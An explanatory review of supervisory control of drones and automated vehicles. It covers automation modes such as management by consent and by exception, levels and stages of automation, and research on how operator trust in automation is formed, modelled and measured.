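# Operator Trust and Preference for Automation Modes in the Supervisory Control of Drones and Automated Vehicles

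## What does a supervising operator do, and what is an automation mode?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes occasionally instead of controlling it continuously. Airline pilots spend most of a flight this way, with the autopilot holding the course. Other operators supervise several drones from a ground station, or help a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver on board) get moving again after it has stopped. These systems usually have several automation modes, which are settings that determine which decisions and actions the system takes and which the operator takes. Changing the mode can change the operator's job from steering by hand to little more than watching a screen.

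Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on remote-controlled arms and vehicles. His *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes how signal delays in 1960s experiments forced operators to make a small move, wait for the result and move again. Supervisory control offered a way around the delay. The operator sent a goal, and a computer at the far end used its own sensors to work out the movements.

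Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), which reports on a workshop of nine experts, defines supervisory control in a strict and a looser sense. In the strict sense, the operator sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that closes the control loop itself, meaning it measures the results of its own actions and corrects them. In the looser sense, the computer only condenses data for display and turns the operator's commands into detailed actions. The workshop named trust as one of the central concepts. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that supervisory control creates as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

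### Five roles and four drones

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, add that the roles usually follow in that order and may repeat during a task. (The count is a matter of taste. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, has six, because he lists separately the moment when the supervisor discovers that the machine has failed or finished.)

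In a hypothetical search, an operator supervises four drones looking for the crew of a downed aircraft in a valley. She gives orders to her ground station, which is what Sheridan calls a human-interactive computer. Each drone carries a task-interactive computer, which moves the rudders and reads the sensors.

She plans first, dividing the valley into four sectors and deciding how low the drones may fly and what would justify breaking off. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, examines what goes wrong in each of the same five roles in transport aircraft. Planning errors often occur because the pilot misunderstands how the machine works and makes a plan that would have suited the system he or she had in mind.

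The next task is teaching, which simply means giving instructions. The operator types in waypoints, altitudes and the kind of object to look for. The typical error is a wrong entry. Olson notes that a wrong entry is easier to detect than a bad plan, but that one made before take-off may have no effect for hours, and by then nobody is looking for it.

Monitoring takes up most of the mission, and people are rather bad at it. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits stop scanning their instruments broadly and look only for the indications they expect, so they miss unexpected changes. In one simulator study he cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing evidence of an error failed to notice the error, which he blames on a cluttered display.

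When something looks wrong, the operator intervenes, either by taking the controls or by giving new instructions. She has to diagnose the problem correctly as well as act quickly. At Nagoya in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 accidentally engaged the autopilot's go-around mode, which is designed to climb away from the runway. The crew kept trying to land. According to Olson, they never worked out why the aircraft resisted them, and it stalled and crashed. The operator also learns from each operation and uses what she learned to plan the next one. If she finds that the drones lose their radio link behind the eastern ridge, she can plan around the ridge tomorrow, though a wrong conclusion would lead to a faulty plan.

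The operator has to divide her time among these roles. Chen and colleagues point out that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were, and that operators can supervise fewer vehicles when the vehicles need more manual work. They cite an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) in which participants could handle 16 missiles before performance declined. However, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reports that soldiers' ordinary duties severely limit their ability to supervise even one unmanned vehicle. These findings are compatible because the number of vehicles a person can manage depends on how much work each one requires and on what else the person has to do. There is therefore probably no general answer to whether four drones are too many.

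### One detour in four modes

Halfway through the mission, the ground station receives a warning. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles has switched on ahead of the second drone. Either the operator or the automation has to plan a detour and decide whether the drone should fly it.

Under manual control, the operator reads the warning, estimates the reach of the missiles on the map, draws new waypoints and sends them herself, and nobody watches the other three drones while she does this.

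In management by consent, the system proposes an action and may carry it out only after the operator approves. For example, the control station calculates a detour and draws it on the map, but the drone stays on its old route until the operator accepts the detour. She can also reject it and draw her own.

In management by exception, the system acts on its own unless the operator vetoes or overrides it. The same detour appears on the map, this time with a 20-second countdown, and the drone takes the detour if she does nothing before the countdown ends.

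Under full automation, the drone turns without waiting for the operator. She may see the new course on the map, but she cannot stop the turn.

Consent and exception look almost alike on the screen, and an attentive operator would end up with the same route in both. The results differ when she is busy. Suppose she spends 40 seconds on the radio while the drone flies at 30 metres per second. Under consent, it gets 1.2 kilometres closer to the radar before she looks at the proposal, while under exception it turns after 600 metres. But if the warning was false and the radar belongs to a friendly unit, the delay under consent does no harm, whereas under exception the drone has left its sector and may have skipped the part where the crew on the ground is lying. Which default is better depends on how often the warnings are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

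The operator also has to know which mode is on. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg tried to program a glide path of 3.0 degrees. Olson explains that, because of the active autopilot mode, the system interpreted the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. Human factors researchers call this a mode error. In the drone mission, an operator would make a mode error if she believed she was working by consent, put off deciding on the detour, and then found that the drone had already taken it.

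### Who may change the mode

Some systems keep one mode for the whole mission, while others can change modes along the way. In adaptable automation, the operator changes the mode. For example, our operator switches from consent to exception when the radio gets busy and switches back when it goes quiet. In adaptive automation, the system changes the mode, for example when the operator's performance falls. The station might switch to exception by itself after three proposals in a row go unanswered. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list other possible triggers, such as a critical event in the mission, signs of strain in the operator's heart rate, or a model's prediction that the next few minutes will be hard.

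In mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the system may start a change of mode, but whichever starts it may not have the authority to complete it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that early versions of adaptive systems should leave that authority with the operator. The system could either ask for permission to switch the automation on or announce that it will do so unless the operator overrides it. These options are management by consent and management by exception, applied to the mode instead of the detour. A full description of a system therefore has to cover both who decides the drone's route and who decides the mode. Experiments that directly compare adaptive and adaptable designs are a separate subject.

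### Ten levels

Engineers often place modes on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and a mode's position on this scale is its level of automation. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their arms. The middle column below follows the version that Chen and colleagues adapted from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column applies the scale to the detour.

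| Level | What the computer does | The second drone and the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out the detour and sends it (manual control) |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | She chooses among all routes that avoid the radar |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | She chooses among three routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | She sees one route and has to send it herself |
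| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | She approves and the drone turns (management by consent) |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone turns after 20 seconds unless she stops it (management by exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary | The drone turns and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | She finds out if she queries the drone |
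| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it "decides" to | She may or may not get a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | The drone turns and she has no say (full automation) |

The steps between levels change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the number of options shrinks. Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts in any case, and the levels differ only in what the operator is told about it. A form of management by exception in which the operator cannot veto the drone's turn beforehand but can call the drone back afterwards would be closer to level 7 than to level 6. Chen and colleagues warn that at the top of the scale, monitoring becomes purely a vigilance task, a long, uneventful watch that can make operators complacent.

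### Four stages, and the dispute about levels

The main objection to such scales is that a single number doesn't show which function the machine has taken over. At one ground station, for example, the operator has to spot the radar in the video herself, and the station then proposes a detour for her approval. A second station detects the radar, works out its range, proposes the detour and waits for approval. Both are at level 5 for the detour, but the operator of the first station has much more to do and will notice different things.

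The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens deals with this by splitting the task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

- acquiring information (picking up the radar signal)
- analysing it (working out how far the missiles reach and which drone will come within range)
- deciding (choosing a detour)
- acting (sending the drone along it)

A mode is then a profile of four values, one for each stage. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, a fielded American missile defence system. Its automation is fairly high in the first three stages and low in the fourth, so that a human keeps control over executing an action. It would be hard to choose a single number for the whole system. This arrangement is close to what this report calls management by consent.

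An experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007), described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, indicates that the stage being automated also affects results. Participants in a battlefield simulation had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. One aid automated only the information stages, listing possible pairings with facts such as distances and leaving the choice open. Three others automated the decision to increasing degrees by giving a ranked list of all pairings, the top three, or only the best one. The aids were right 80 per cent or 60 per cent of the time. When the advice was correct, the decision aids improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and the benefit grew from the ranked list to the single best choice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

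Both sides of the dispute can cite this experiment. Critics of levels can point out that the damage from bad advice depended on which function the machine had taken over, but not on the level of automation within the decision stage. Defenders usually reply that levels still rank the modes within a single experiment, where the task and displays stay the same, though this is a more modest claim than levels were originally meant to support. Rovira and colleagues could predict and find a benefit that rose from low to medium to high because everything else stayed the same.

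Even there, performance need not rise or fall steadily with the level of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a study of a dynamic control task, compared different ways of generating options. Human and computer together did significantly worse than either alone, which an experiment testing only the two ends of the scale would not have shown.

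David Kaber of North Carolina State University reopened the argument about levels of automation in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World Online, the conceptual criticisms in his paper include that some levels should not be used at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of this and support the complaint that the models' predictions often fail to match what operators do in complex real systems. Sheridan himself, in the same issue, doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing functions between people and machines.

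The order of automation levels seems useful for comparing modes, but the level numbers do not. A study can clearly compare management by consent with management by exception if it tests both on the same simulator with the same task. Comparing level 5 in one laboratory with level 6 in another is unclear, because the two studies may have automated different stages.

### Trust, reliance, preference and performance

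Once a system has several modes, one can ask four separate questions about an operator and any of them. Everyday language runs them together.

Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve the operator's goals in an uncertain situation where the operator is vulnerable. Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the automation, accepting its proposals or checking it less. A stated preference is the mode an operator says they would rather use, and a revealed preference is the mode an operator selects when free to choose. Performance is how well the work gets done, which in the search mission could mean the area covered, the time until the drones find the crew, or the number of drones lost.

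An operator can use a mode she neither trusts nor prefers and still perform well with it, all in a single mission. Our operator distrusts management by exception because last month it twice sent drones off course to avoid harmless radars. Today she is busy with constant radio traffic, and with four drones in the air she cannot answer every proposal in time. She switches to management by exception and lets each detour go ahead. The drones find the crew in 50 minutes, and all four return. After the mission she tells a colleague that she would much rather have used management by consent.

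The operator has little trust in management by exception but relies on it heavily, and she says she prefers management by consent. The station's log shows that she selected management by exception, but her workload left her little choice, so the selection may not reveal a preference. Somebody who had only the log would conclude that she trusts the mode, while her remark to the colleague, taken alone, would lead them to expect her to avoid it.

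Her good performance does not show which mode suits her best either, because she would have to fly comparable missions by consent to find out. If she then did worse, this would be a preference-performance dissociation, in which a person prefers one mode but performs best with another. Designers have reason to expect such cases. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo had simulator results in favour of adaptive automation but still warned that many operators, especially those who value their manual control skills, may be unwilling to let a computer decide when to use automation.

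The successful search also does not show that her distrust was a mistake. Whether it was depends on calibration, the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. If no friendly radar switched on that afternoon, the search did not test the mode in the situation where it had failed when she used it before.

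## How does trust in automation grow and fall?

The operator in the search mission distrusts management by exception because it sent drones on two needless detours last month. She presumably trusted it more before that, and her trust may well change again. Much of what researchers know about such changes comes from simple experiments in which people run a simulated plant, part of its automation breaks, and they rate their trust after every trial.

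### What trust rests on

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude towards a system, shaped by the operator's beliefs about it. Trust, together with factors such as workload and her confidence in her own skill, shapes her intention to rely on the system. She then relies on it unless something prevents her, such as a lack of time to switch the automation on.

The beliefs at the start of the chain are about the automation's performance, process and purpose, which Lee and See call the bases of trust. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether the operator is using it for that.

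If the operator has watched the ground station plan thirty good detours, she knows something about its performance. If she also knows that the station looks up each radar in a table and keeps the drone outside the listed range, she knows something about its process and can guess that an unlisted radar will cause trouble. If she reads in the manual that the station was designed for flat country, she has a reason to be careful in a valley even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

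People use one kind of knowledge to fill gaps in another, inferring from good results that the method is sound, or from a sound method that good results will continue. Lee and See expect trust to fall when such inferences clash with what the operator observes, and to be more fragile when it rests on only one kind of knowledge.

Much of people's trust in automation forms without deliberate reasoning. Lee and See argue that people also judge a system by the category they put it in and by what others say about it, and that trust is ultimately a feeling that affects how they interpret new evidence. In one experiment they cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect.

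Trust that is about right on average can also be a poor guide. Lee and See say that trust has low resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low specificity when the operator holds one opinion of the whole system instead of judging each function or mode separately, or when her trust reflects the system's long-run average capability and doesn't change with current conditions. An operator who trusts the route planner over flat ground but not among hills has fairly specific trust.

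### Disposition, situation and learning

In their systematic review *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust into three layers according to its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as risk, workload and how alert the person is. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or similar ones, and it changes with use.

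*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports an experiment that helps separate disposition from learning. The 75 participants, on average 23 years old, memorised a series of pictures. In each of 40 trials, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from an automated aid, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group.

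Reliability mattered most to final trust, which was about 1.3 points higher for each extra percentage point of reliability. People's disposition to trust machines, which the researchers measured beforehand with a questionnaire, also predicted final trust, with each point on the questionnaire corresponding to about 0.45 points of trust. But disposition had no significant effect on how much trust changed after a single success or failure. People inclined to trust machines seem to have trusted the automation more throughout, while reacting to events much like everyone else.

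Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, write that the tendency to trust is influential early in a relationship, after which evidence about the other party becomes the main influence. Yang and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since most participants finished the 40 trials in about nine minutes, but the result doesn't show how much the tendency to trust still matters after a year in the job.

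Trusting people aren't necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using, but present this as an idea to investigate.

### The pasteurisation plant

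The best-known experiments on learned trust used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid such as milk to kill germs. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray began this work at Toronto, and John Lee continued it with Moray. In Lee and Moray's *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial.

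In their summary of the experiment, Yang and colleagues place the pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, add that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

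After a brief fault, trust recovered gradually but not fully. During a lasting fault, it kept falling until participants understood what was wrong and learned to work around it. This makes sense if trust depends partly on process, because an operator who knows that a pump always delivers too little can set the target higher.

Participants also rated the three bases of trust separately. According to Lee and See, changes in the plant's output mostly affected performance ratings, while a fault mostly affected process ratings. This supports the idea that people can tell the bases apart. However, participants were told in the instructions that they would assess "the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability, among other things. Dekarske and colleagues point out that this may have encouraged people to tie their trust to performance and ignore outside causes.

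Muir and Moray (1996) used a similar plant and found that operators used automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored trusted automation less. A small error of unpredictable size damaged trust more than a large constant one, and trust tended to depend on the worst behaviour operators had seen.

Muir and Moray also examined whether distrust spreads. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, reports that when a pump's display was faulty, operators also lost some trust in the pump's control system, although the control system worked well. Their distrust did not spread to similar but independent equipment. In the search mission, one station plans the detours for all four drones, so a bad detour by one drone could reasonably be expected to lower trust in the other three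 drones' detours.

One finding from these experiments, the order in which trust develops, is in doubt, and it would be unwise to design training around it. Muir had expected trust in machines to develop as trust between partners was thought to, from predictability to dependability to faith. She and Moray found the reverse, with faith coming first. Lee and See's explanation is that participants had read what the automation was for before they saw it do anything. But Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), who programmed a new version of the plant for two further experiments, report that their own earlier attempt had failed to replicate the order.

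### Why recovery is slow

Lee and See offer a good explanation for the incomplete recovery. An operator who loses trust in a pump controller switches to manual, so she can no longer see how well the controller would perform. Even if it has been repaired, she has no evidence of this. Low trust therefore reduces reliance, which leaves little opportunity for trust to grow.

The loop between trust and use can magnify small differences in initial trust. Suppose one operator trusts a new system just enough to switch it on and another trusts it slightly less. The first sees it succeed and comes to trust it more, while the second keeps working by hand and learns nothing about the system.

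The strength of the loop depends on the mode. Under management by consent, the operator sees the proposed detour even if she rejects it, so she can compare it with her own route, which she can't do under manual control with the planner off. If Lee and See are right, an operator who has lost trust should recover it faster by going back to consent than to manual control, although the plant experiments didn't test this.

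Trust can also recover fully. The Eurocontrol review describes a later plant experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues in which faults reduced trust abruptly and fault-free operation restored it. Lee and See cite evidence that people who first encounter a system when it is unreliable continue to trust it less after it improves, and that trust stays higher when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and rises.

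### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray described the course of trust with a time-series equation, which predicts each rating from the one before it and from recent events:

$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1\,(P_t + \phi_2 P_{t-1}) + A_2\,(F_t + \phi_3 F_{t-1}) + a_t$$

Here *t* is the number of the trial.

- $T_{t-1}$ is the previous rating, and φ₁ is the share of it that carries over. A value near 1 means that trust changes slowly.
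- $P_t$ is how well the plant did on the current trial, and A₁ is the weight it has.
- $P_{t-1}$ is how well the plant did on the previous trial. Its weight is A₁ multiplied by φ₂.
- $F_t$ indicates a fault on the current trial. A₂ is negative if faults reduce trust.
- $F_{t-1}$ does the same for the previous trial, with the weight A₂ multiplied by φ₃.
- $a_t$ is the random part that the other terms leave unexplained.

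Faults can affect trust separately from performance. An operator who notices a broken pump and takes over may keep output high, but her trust in the pump can still fall.

The effect of a fault on trust fades over later trials. Suppose, for illustration, that φ₁ is 0.6, A₂ is −2 and φ₃ is 0.2, and that a fault lasts one trial and leaves the output unchanged. Trust is then 2 points lower on that trial than it would have been without the fault. On the next trial it is 1.6 points lower, with 1.2 points carried over from the previous rating and 0.4 from the term for the previous trial's fault. After that, the shortfall shrinks by 40 per cent each trial, to 0.96 and then 0.58 points.

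The model's equation includes only the previous trial, but that trial's trust rating already contains the effects of everything before it. The Eurocontrol review therefore goes a little too far when it concludes from this model that only the one or two most recent experiences affect trust during work. Its conclusion would be roughly right with φ₁ at 0.6, because an event's influence would shrink to under 1 per cent after ten trials, but with φ₁ at 0.95 about 60 per cent would remain.

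Lee's thesis reports that a time-series model explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. Trust was one of the model's inputs, along with self-confidence and individual biases. This much-quoted range measures how well the model accounted for reliance, so it is weak evidence of how well trust itself can be predicted.

### A simpler rule, worked through

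A rule with only two numbers reproduces a surprising amount of this. All the numbers in it are an illustration. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.50. Each success closes 10 per cent of the gap between current trust and 1, and each failure cuts trust by 40 per cent:

$$\text{success: } T \leftarrow T + 0.10\,(1-T) \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } T \leftarrow 0.60\,T$$

The first success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.55. The tenth adds only about 0.02, bringing trust to 0.83, because trust is already closer to its maximum. One failure then returns it to 0.50, where it started.

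This captures the slow growth and rapid loss of trust that Lee and Moray found. It also makes current trust depend on past trust, and it gives failures more weight when trust is high.

Trust recovers too easily under this rule, though. Ten more successes bring it back to 0.83, and only if the operator keeps the automation on and watches them. The rule also treats all failures alike, whether they are small unpredictable errors or large constant ones. Under the rule, a lasting fault would drive trust almost to zero, even if the operator had learned to work around it. Because the starting value soon stops mattering, the rule can't represent the lasting effect of a bad first impression.

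Yang and colleagues' data allow a check on the size of the steps. In the long run, the rule's average trust settles where expected gains equal expected losses. If the automation succeeds with probability *r*, this means

$$0.10\,r\,(1-T) = 0.40\,(1-r)\,T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{0.10\,r}{0.40 - 0.30\,r}$$

For aids that are right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, the trust predicted by the rule settles at 0.37, 0.50 and 0.69. The participants' average trust after 40 trials was 0.57, 0.74 and 0.82 on the same scale. The rule puts the aids in the right order, but its trust values are much too low. A wrong recommendation actually lowered trust by only about 4 or 5 points out of 100, while a right one raised it by between 1 and 2.

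Failures still lowered trust about three times as much as successes raised it, even though some participants saw the aid fail in 12 of 40 trials. The drops were probably smaller than 40 per cent because little was at stake and the researchers had told everyone that the aid was imperfect. A rare fault in a system that has always worked is more surprising, so a single pair of percentages for gains and drops in trust is unlikely to fit both situations.

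### Why easy mistakes cost more

Operators may also lose more trust when automation fails at something they find easy. An operator may forgive a route planner for missing a faint radar signal that she could barely make out herself, but if it misses a strong signal in the middle of her screen, she may start to doubt everything else it does.

This can be a sensible inference, because a good system rarely fails at easy tasks, so such a failure is stronger evidence that the system is poor. Suppose she thinks the planner is equally likely to be good or poor. A good planner misses 1 per cent of obvious radars and 30 per cent of faint ones, and a poor planner misses 20 per cent and 50 per cent. The probability that the planner is poor then rises from 50 to about 63 per cent if it misses a faint radar, or to 95 per cent if it misses an obvious one.

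In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had participants search for targets with the help of an aid that missed either easy or difficult ones. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and they performed worse overall.

This inference is weak because it assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for software. A colleague who misses obvious things will usually miss subtle ones too, but software can fail on an image that anyone would recognise and still outperform people on images they find extremely hard. An operator who rejects the software's advice on hard cases because it failed on an easy one may lose help where she needs it.

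Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. Operators notice when the automation gets an easy task wrong. On a hard task with no feedback, they may never find out about the mistake, so they have no reason to trust the automation less.

Yang and colleagues gave feedback after every trial and recorded whether participants had been right before they saw the advice, which offers another way to look at the question. Two combinations were too rare to analyse. The others gave these average changes in trust:

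| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust rose more after correct advice when the person's initial answer was wrong (1.9 points) than when it was right (1.2 points), a clear difference. Trust fell more after bad advice when the initial answer was right (5.0 points) than when it was wrong (4.2 points), but this difference was only marginal (p = 0.07). The second comparison also mixes the person's initial accuracy with the aid's effect on their answer. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, the aid had agreed with the person in the 4.2-point cases, whereas in the 5.0-point cases it had talked them out of a correct answer.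 When participants were right and ignored the bad advice, trust fell by only 3.7 points.

This experiment gives only weak support to the easy-error effect. It better supports an outcome bias, meaning that people judge a decision by how things turned out. The same kind of bad advice reduced trust significantly more when the final answer was wrong than when the participant still got it right. This suggests that supervisors may learn too little from near misses.

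### Estimating trust while the operator works

An adaptive system could use an estimate of the operator's trust, for example to decide when to explain a detour in more detail. Asking the operator to rate their trust every minute would be a nuisance, so researchers build models that estimate it from other information.

The 2020 survey *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* sorts earlier trust models into regression, time-series, qualitative, probabilistic and neural-network models. It also repeats robotics researcher Munjal Desai's objection that such models leave out many factors that matter with robots, including workload, the interface and whether the robot is nearby or far away. In *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival*, Trujillo began to build a trust function for drone operators at NASA. Its inputs are the information displayed about the drone's intentions and the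 limits on what the drone may do. She considers linear regression a promising method.

Other models treat trust as a hidden quantity. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) describe one by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek that infers trust from the system's performance and the operator's behaviour. But behaviour also has other causes. Our operator let every detour go ahead because she was busy on the radio, and a model without data on her workload could easily overestimate her trust.

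Guo and Yang's own model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The first grows with successes and the second with failures, and average trust is the first divided by their sum. For example, if both numbers start at 5, each success adds 1 to the first, and each failure adds 3 to the second, then average trust is 0.75 after ten successes, and a failure lowers it to 0.65. After a hundred successes it is 0.95, and a failure lowers it only to 0.93. Each outcome therefore changes trust less as experience grows, which the two-percentage rule cannot reproduce. Yang and colleagues report that the model predicts trust better than existing ones, though Yang helped to develop it.

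Dekarske and colleagues tested whether accounting for the order of events improves predictions of trust. They had 80 people search a grid on a screen alongside automated searchers that reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the objects they found. They used each searcher's capability and way of moving to predict the trust rating after each of 63 trials. Adding a time-series component moderately improved predictions of the next rating. It worked better for the group in which capability changed from trial to trial than for the group in which it stayed constant for 21 trials at a time.

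*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent model for estimating trust. In the study, 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors while also solving subtraction problems. They could report a rise or fall in trust at any time, in steps of 5 percentage points. The model's input is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the longer-term average, which measures performance against expectations. The model has separate coefficients for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected performance, so trust can rise and fall at different speeds.

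The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session, tested it on the second, and then grouped people whose trust behaved similarly. About 59 per cent were "ambivalent", 33 per cent "pessimistic" (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it) and 8 per cent "optimistic" (the reverse). If this holds up, the typical curve of slow growth and sudden loss is partly an average over people whose trust changes in different ways. But even in the ambivalent group, the coefficient for poor performance was nearly three times the one for good performance, so the asymmetry remains.

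The group models had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone. Two of the three also did better than models fitted to individuals, probably because one session per person was too little data and the individual models fitted noise. With group models, designers would only have to work out which group a new operator belongs to.

The division into groups is less well supported. The optimistic group contains about four people. For the pessimistic group, both performance coefficients were negative, which taken literally means that finding survivors faster than expected lowered trust. The comparison also used the largest error in each set of predictions, which is a poor guide to the model's typical error.

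Bodily signals could reduce the need for self-reports. Li and colleagues describe a system for automated driving that estimates trust from skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements. Its developers still need another measure of trust to train it on, and any flaws in that measure will carry over into the system's estimates.

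## How are trust and preference measured?

The ratings used to train a trust-estimating system usually come from a questionnaire. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the available measures of trust into what people report, what they do and how their bodies respond. Researchers measure operators' preferences with other tools, most of them borrowed from psychology and economics.

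### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Jian scale. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built it from words instead of a theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words had to do with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust, and 30 more rated the similarity of every pair among the 30 most relevant words. The researchers grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each of the twelve groups.

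Someone who has used a system rates 12 statements about it from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system".

Jian and colleagues developed their scale without having anyone operate an automated system. They called it a proposal and asked others to validate it in experiments that vary the quality of a system. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), an online collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, add that people rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements. Jian and colleagues didn't report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements.

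Some of the scale's statements are also poor measures of trust. If an operator's familiarity rating rises from 1 to 7 over several sessions, her twelve-item average rises by half a point, even if her other ratings stay the same. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings and that researchers had used it unaltered in at least 100 reports. The skew matters most when researchers treat a rating of 5 out of 7 as evidence that operators trust a system, and less when they compare two modes that the same people rated on the scale.

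Researchers also disagree about whether the scale should give one score or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the words people rated as close to trust were the ones they rated as far from distrust (correlation about −0.95). But this finding is about what words mean, and an operator might still both trust and distrust a route planner, for example because it is usually right but repeatedly does one odd thing.

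Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car, for instance, didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Trust scores differed clearly, averaging 4.1 for the good car and 2.1 for the bad one. A statistical model with a single trust factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though it still missed the usual target on one measure of fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the answers to the five negative statements and the seven positive ones separately.

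*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a validation study from the same year, found the same two groups of statements but kept the single average. It suggests that the split may come from the wording, since all the negative statements fall in one group and people may answer negative statements differently. This is hard to rule out with the existing scale. Still, reporting both scores takes little effort and lets readers see whether a new mode raised trust, lowered distrust or did both.

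Kristin Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI to measure trust in robots, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists it among the widely used tools. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, be dependable, malfunction or communicate with people. Williams and colleagues gave the 14-question version to their supervisors before each session and let them mark questions as not applicable. This is sensible because a question about communicating with people hardly suits a search swarm, but it means that two supervisors' averages can be based on different questions. Anyone who marked all 14 as not applicable was assigned a placeholder trust value of 50 per cent.

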